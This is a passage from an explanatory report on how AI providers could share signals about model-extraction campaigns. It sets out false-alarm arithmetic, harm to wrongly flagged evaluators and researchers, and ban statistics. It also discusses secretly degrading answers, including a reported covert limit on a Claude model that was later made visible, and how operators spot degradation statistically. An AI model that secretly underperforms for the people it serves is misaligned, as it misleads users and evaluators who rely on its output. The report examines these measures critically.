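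Providers could use this kind of summary to describe a campaign's method in plain words, which recipients would then turn into their own searches. But random samples would miss small campaigns. If a campaign made up 0.01% of conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of the campaign's conversations, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them all. A provider could summarise only the traffic it already suspects, but the groups would then be smaller and the people in them easier to recognise.

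The descriptions can also be unfair to users. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the worst, and that it will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. A provider that asked for signs of extraction would need to allow "none" as an answer.

In the pilot, Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Another provider's security team would particularly want these descriptions, which Anthropic could send privately.

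## How often would joint detection accuse the wrong people?

A joint detector could easily accuse more innocent customers than campaign accounts, because almost all customers are innocent and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Requiring a second provider to raise the same alarm would remove most of these false alarms. However, the innocent customers still accused would often come from the same few groups, such as researchers who test AI models.

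### The arithmetic

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 20,000 of them belong to a campaign about the size of the reseller network Anthropic described in February. Suppose also that the provider's detector catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.3% of the innocent ones. The 0.3% is probably optimistic. Liu and colleagues' traffic test did that well in the laboratory, but Khilar got far more false alarms from it on real chatbot traffic.

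The detector flags 18,000 campaign accounts. It also flags 0.3% of the 9.98 million innocent accounts, or about 29,900. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, is about 38% (18,000 out of 47,900). With 100 million total accounts and the same campaign, precision would be below 6%.

Suppose a second provider runs its own detector with the same error rates. For simplicity, assume that every customer has an account at both providers and that the providers can link each customer's two accounts. The table shows the results under different rules for when to act.

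| When the providers act | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider raises an alarm (no sharing) | 18,000 | 29,900 | 38% |
| Both raise an alarm, with independent errors | 16,200 | 90 | 99% |
| Both raise an alarm, and 20% of innocent accounts flagged once are flagged again | 16,200 | 6,000 | 73% |
| Either raises an alarm, with independent errors | 19,800 | 59,800 | 25% |

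Requiring both alarms means missing 1,800 more campaign accounts. That seems a good trade if the errors are independent, but they probably aren't. Someone who sets off an alarm by grading 50,000 exam answers with one company's model may well do the same with another's. The 20% is only an illustration, since no provider has published a real figure, but the result depends heavily on it. Halving each detector's error rate would still leave 3,000 innocent accounts in the third row, whereas making the errors independent would leave 90.

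The 20% could also be an average of two different groups. Perhaps one in five wrongly flagged customers always looks like a campaign, and the rest were flagged by chance. Requiring a second alarm would clear nearly all of those flagged by chance and none of the others. Adding a third provider would then clear few of the remaining 6,000, because their work would look suspicious there too.

The assumption that companies can link every account is also too optimistic. Honest customers often use the same email address and card with every provider, while a careful campaign operator doesn't. If the companies could link all the innocent customers but only a tenth of the campaign accounts, the rule in the third row would catch 1,620 campaign accounts and still flag 6,000 innocent ones. Precision would be 21%, which is lower than one provider would achieve alone.

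### Who looks like a campaign?

Evaluators, who measure what AI models can do, are most at risk from this kind of error. They send standard sets of questions to every major model, usually automatically and often within a day of its release. An alarm at a second provider adds almost no evidence that an evaluator is guilty, because the job requires sending the same questions to every provider.

Academic researchers and some software companies also use methods that appear in extraction campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum describes operators who submit a chain of thought and ask the model to criticise and improve it. A company that makes maths tutoring software might do the same with pupils' work. Researchers who test a model's safeguards are at even greater risk of being wrongly accused, because they deliberately send prompts that the terms of use may forbid. Some already worry that they will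 lose their accounts for good-faith testing.

A firm that produces synthetic training data may have a contract with Provider A that allows distillation and use Provider B's model for a separate job that B also allows. If A's security team doesn't know about the contract and sends B a warning, B sees similar prompts and has no reason to doubt the warning. Large businesses with heavy automated workloads could be wrongly accused in the same way.

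A provider can rightly close a reseller's accounts even if most of the requests are harmless, because the reseller has broken the provider's terms. But the provider makes a mistake if it treats the reseller's individual customers as members of the campaign and passes on details that identify them. Shared IP addresses cause similar errors, because one careless entry on a list could make everyone at a university a suspect at every provider that uses the list.

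In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies* (O'Brien, 2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He still thought sharing information between AI companies could help.

A shared list of approved researchers would protect some of these people. But operators have already exploited educational accounts and security research programmes to get access to Claude, and they would try to join the list too.

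### Wrongful bans so far

Anthropic's published figures on appeals against bans of every kind give a rough idea of how often a provider bans accounts by mistake. The table combines three of Anthropic's half-yearly reports. The number of bans for the second half of 2025 comes from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which takes it from Anthropic's transparency page.

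| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 (Anthropic (2025)) | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 (Anthropic) | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 (Anthropic) | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or became more willing to correct them.

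The 42,000 is probably well below the number of wrongful bans. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal, and some innocent people must have given up or gone to a competitor. But the 11% doesn't apply to all 11.4 million bans, because someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Most of the bans may also have been unrelated to extraction.

Mistakenly suspending a Google account can cut someone off from email, photos, files and every outside service they log into through Google. In November 2026, a developer lost his account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed the systems it uses to detect hijacked accounts, according to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*. Google said the suspension was unrelated to the developer's use of AI. For misuse of Gemini or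 Antigravity, Google says it gives a warning first and then disables only that service.

### When one mistake spreads

Sharing flags multiplies errors if every provider refuses any customer whom one provider has flagged. Suppose six providers do this, with the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, about 178,000 innocent people lose access to all six services. Without sharing, the six detectors would make about the same number of mistakes, but nearly everyone affected would lose only one service. Sharing therefore raises the total number of wrongly closed accounts from about 180,000 to more than a million.

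Banks and credit bureaus have made this kind of mistake. In Britain, a bank that believes a customer has committed fraud can file a marker with Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members share such records. The marker can stay on record for six years. Cifas tells members not to refuse people because of a marker alone, but a marker can make it very hard to open a bank account. Some people learn they have one only after being refused.

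The US credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses a service that compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other banned people. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of an alert from this service. When his case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, it covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the alerts for 1,853 of them to other businesses over a seven-month period. The court let only those 1,853 seek damages over the inaccurate alerts, because it found no concrete harm to people whose alerts had stayed inside the company.

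Platforms' lists of forbidden content can repeat an error even faster. Meta once added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of images that its software removed automatically. Of the 215 people who appealed the removals, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, took up a case. This was one company's internal list, so correcting it should have been easy. If six companies had copied the entry, each would have had to learn of the mistake and delete it. Lantern and GIFCT reduce this risk by letting each member decide what to do about a match.

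### What each response costs the innocent

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. If it asks the 29,900 innocent customers in the example to complete a five-minute identity check, they lose about 2,500 hours in total. If it suspends them and takes three days to reinstate each one, they lose almost 90,000 days of access.

An identity check is a minor burden only for people who can pass it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Identity checks also require people to hand over more personal data,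 which works against the aim of protecting their privacy.

Rate limits are easier to reverse. Most people would never notice a limit on simultaneous requests, but an evaluator with a deadline would, and so would a business whose customers were waiting for answers.

A provider can also charge for requests it blocks, as Anthropic does. According to 许, the company charges only when the safeguard that blocked the request has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This is a useful precedent because it ties the penalty to a measured error rate. But a legitimate customer may still pay for a request and get no answer, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out.

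Suspension does the most obvious damage, especially if a company has built a product on the model. Whole organisations have reportedly lost access to Claude all at once. A provider should suspend only accounts that its own staff have examined, except in emergencies when waiting would be dangerous.

### Altering answers in secret

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended another measure, to "subtly alter responses" to suspected extraction attempts. According to SecureWorld, the provider could have the model reason in less depth, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The provider would not tell the account holder.

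The agencies favor secrecy because an operator who knows that an account gets worse answers can move to another account or route. An operator who doesn't know may waste time and money training on poor data. The agencies say providers should still tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

It is less clear how certain a provider should be before it alters an account's answers. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice concerns "high-confidence" malicious requests. Even at 95% precision, a provider that altered answers for 16,200 campaign accounts would also alter them for about 850 innocent customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that these customers would have no way to know. They couldn't appeal, and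 some might act on a poor answer about a contract or a medical question.

The exception for evaluators works only if the provider knows who they are. An independent researcher with an ordinary account could publish test scores for a secretly weakened model and mislead everyone who relied on those scores. Now that the advice is public, any customer with heavy traffic can reasonably wonder whether it applies to them.

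Secrecy may also hide countermeasures from innocent customers better than from operators, because ordinary customers have no ready test for them. The agencies say that the accused companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of problems. An operator who sends 400 of them through an account expects about 320 correct answers, and chance alone would rarely shift that by more than 16. If the provider's changes reduce the score to 70%, the operator gets about 280 and knows that something is wrong.

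A different but correct line of reasoning would be harder to detect this way, because the score would stay the same, and it would do much less harm to an innocent customer. Providers that want to follow the agencies' advice should start with this approach, although it might have little effect on a student model's training.

Anthropic tried hidden restrictions for a different purpose three months before the advisory. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that it would limit the model's help with advanced AI development in ways "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert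 said it was "appalling" to weaken a tool he used for his work in this way.

Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restrictions but made them visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said it would openly switch flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for each refusal. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose requests by their subject, while the agencies want providers to target suspected operators. But the case suggests that customers mind the secrecy at least as much as the restriction.

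A visible downgrade gives an operator useful information, but it lets an innocent customer complain or go elsewhere. A determined operator could quickly discover a large drop in quality anyway, so hiding one seems to add too little benefit to justify the harm to innocent customers.

### How to limit the damage

The most important safeguard is to treat a shared flag as a reason to review an account, never as a reason to block it. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of the 47,900 accounts that one detector flagged, the reviews would take about 8,000 hours, or four to five years of one person's working time. A large provider could afford that, and reviewing accounts in groups would be quicker.

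The second provider also needs evidence of its own. Suppose provider A flags a customer, and provider B flags the same customer only because A did. If provider C receives both flags, it may think two companies reached the same conclusion independently, and a mistake by A can look better supported each time another provider repeats it. Each flag should record where the evidence came from and whether the sender has found anything new.

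Different kinds of evidence help more than more alarms of the same kind. An evaluator's prompts may look suspicious to every provider, but evaluators usually have a real name, a matching payment card and published results. If the first alarm came from prompts or timing, a reviewer should check identity next, and could ask the customer what the work is for. The operator of an extraction campaign can lie, but a false answer still gives the provider something to check.

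Flags should expire, because a six-year record like a Cifas marker would mostly catch people who later used a reseller's old address or phone number. When a provider clears a customer, it should send a withdrawal to everyone who received the flag, and they should reopen any decision that relied on it. Providers would have to keep a record of who received each flag, even after deleting the underlying evidence.

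Appeals should work the same way. A customer who has lost access at three companies shouldn't have to prove the same point three times. The company that restricted the account should tell the customer that a shared signal played a part, unless doing so would seriously damage an investigation. It should also pass the appeal to the company that sent the signal, so the customer doesn't have to find out which one it was. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal. But appeals can't replace checks before a ban, because so few people use them.

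Providers should also publish their error rates. The false-positive rate alone isn't enough, because in the original example a rate of 0.1% would still mean that about 10,000 of the 28,000 flagged accounts were innocent. A sharing group could report how many flags its members investigated, confirmed and withdrew, and how many bans they overturned. It could also have an outside auditor review a random sample of flagged accounts. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points, provided the auditor could tell which accounts were innocent. A random sample might include very few evaluators and researchers, so they could volunteer accounts for a separate test.
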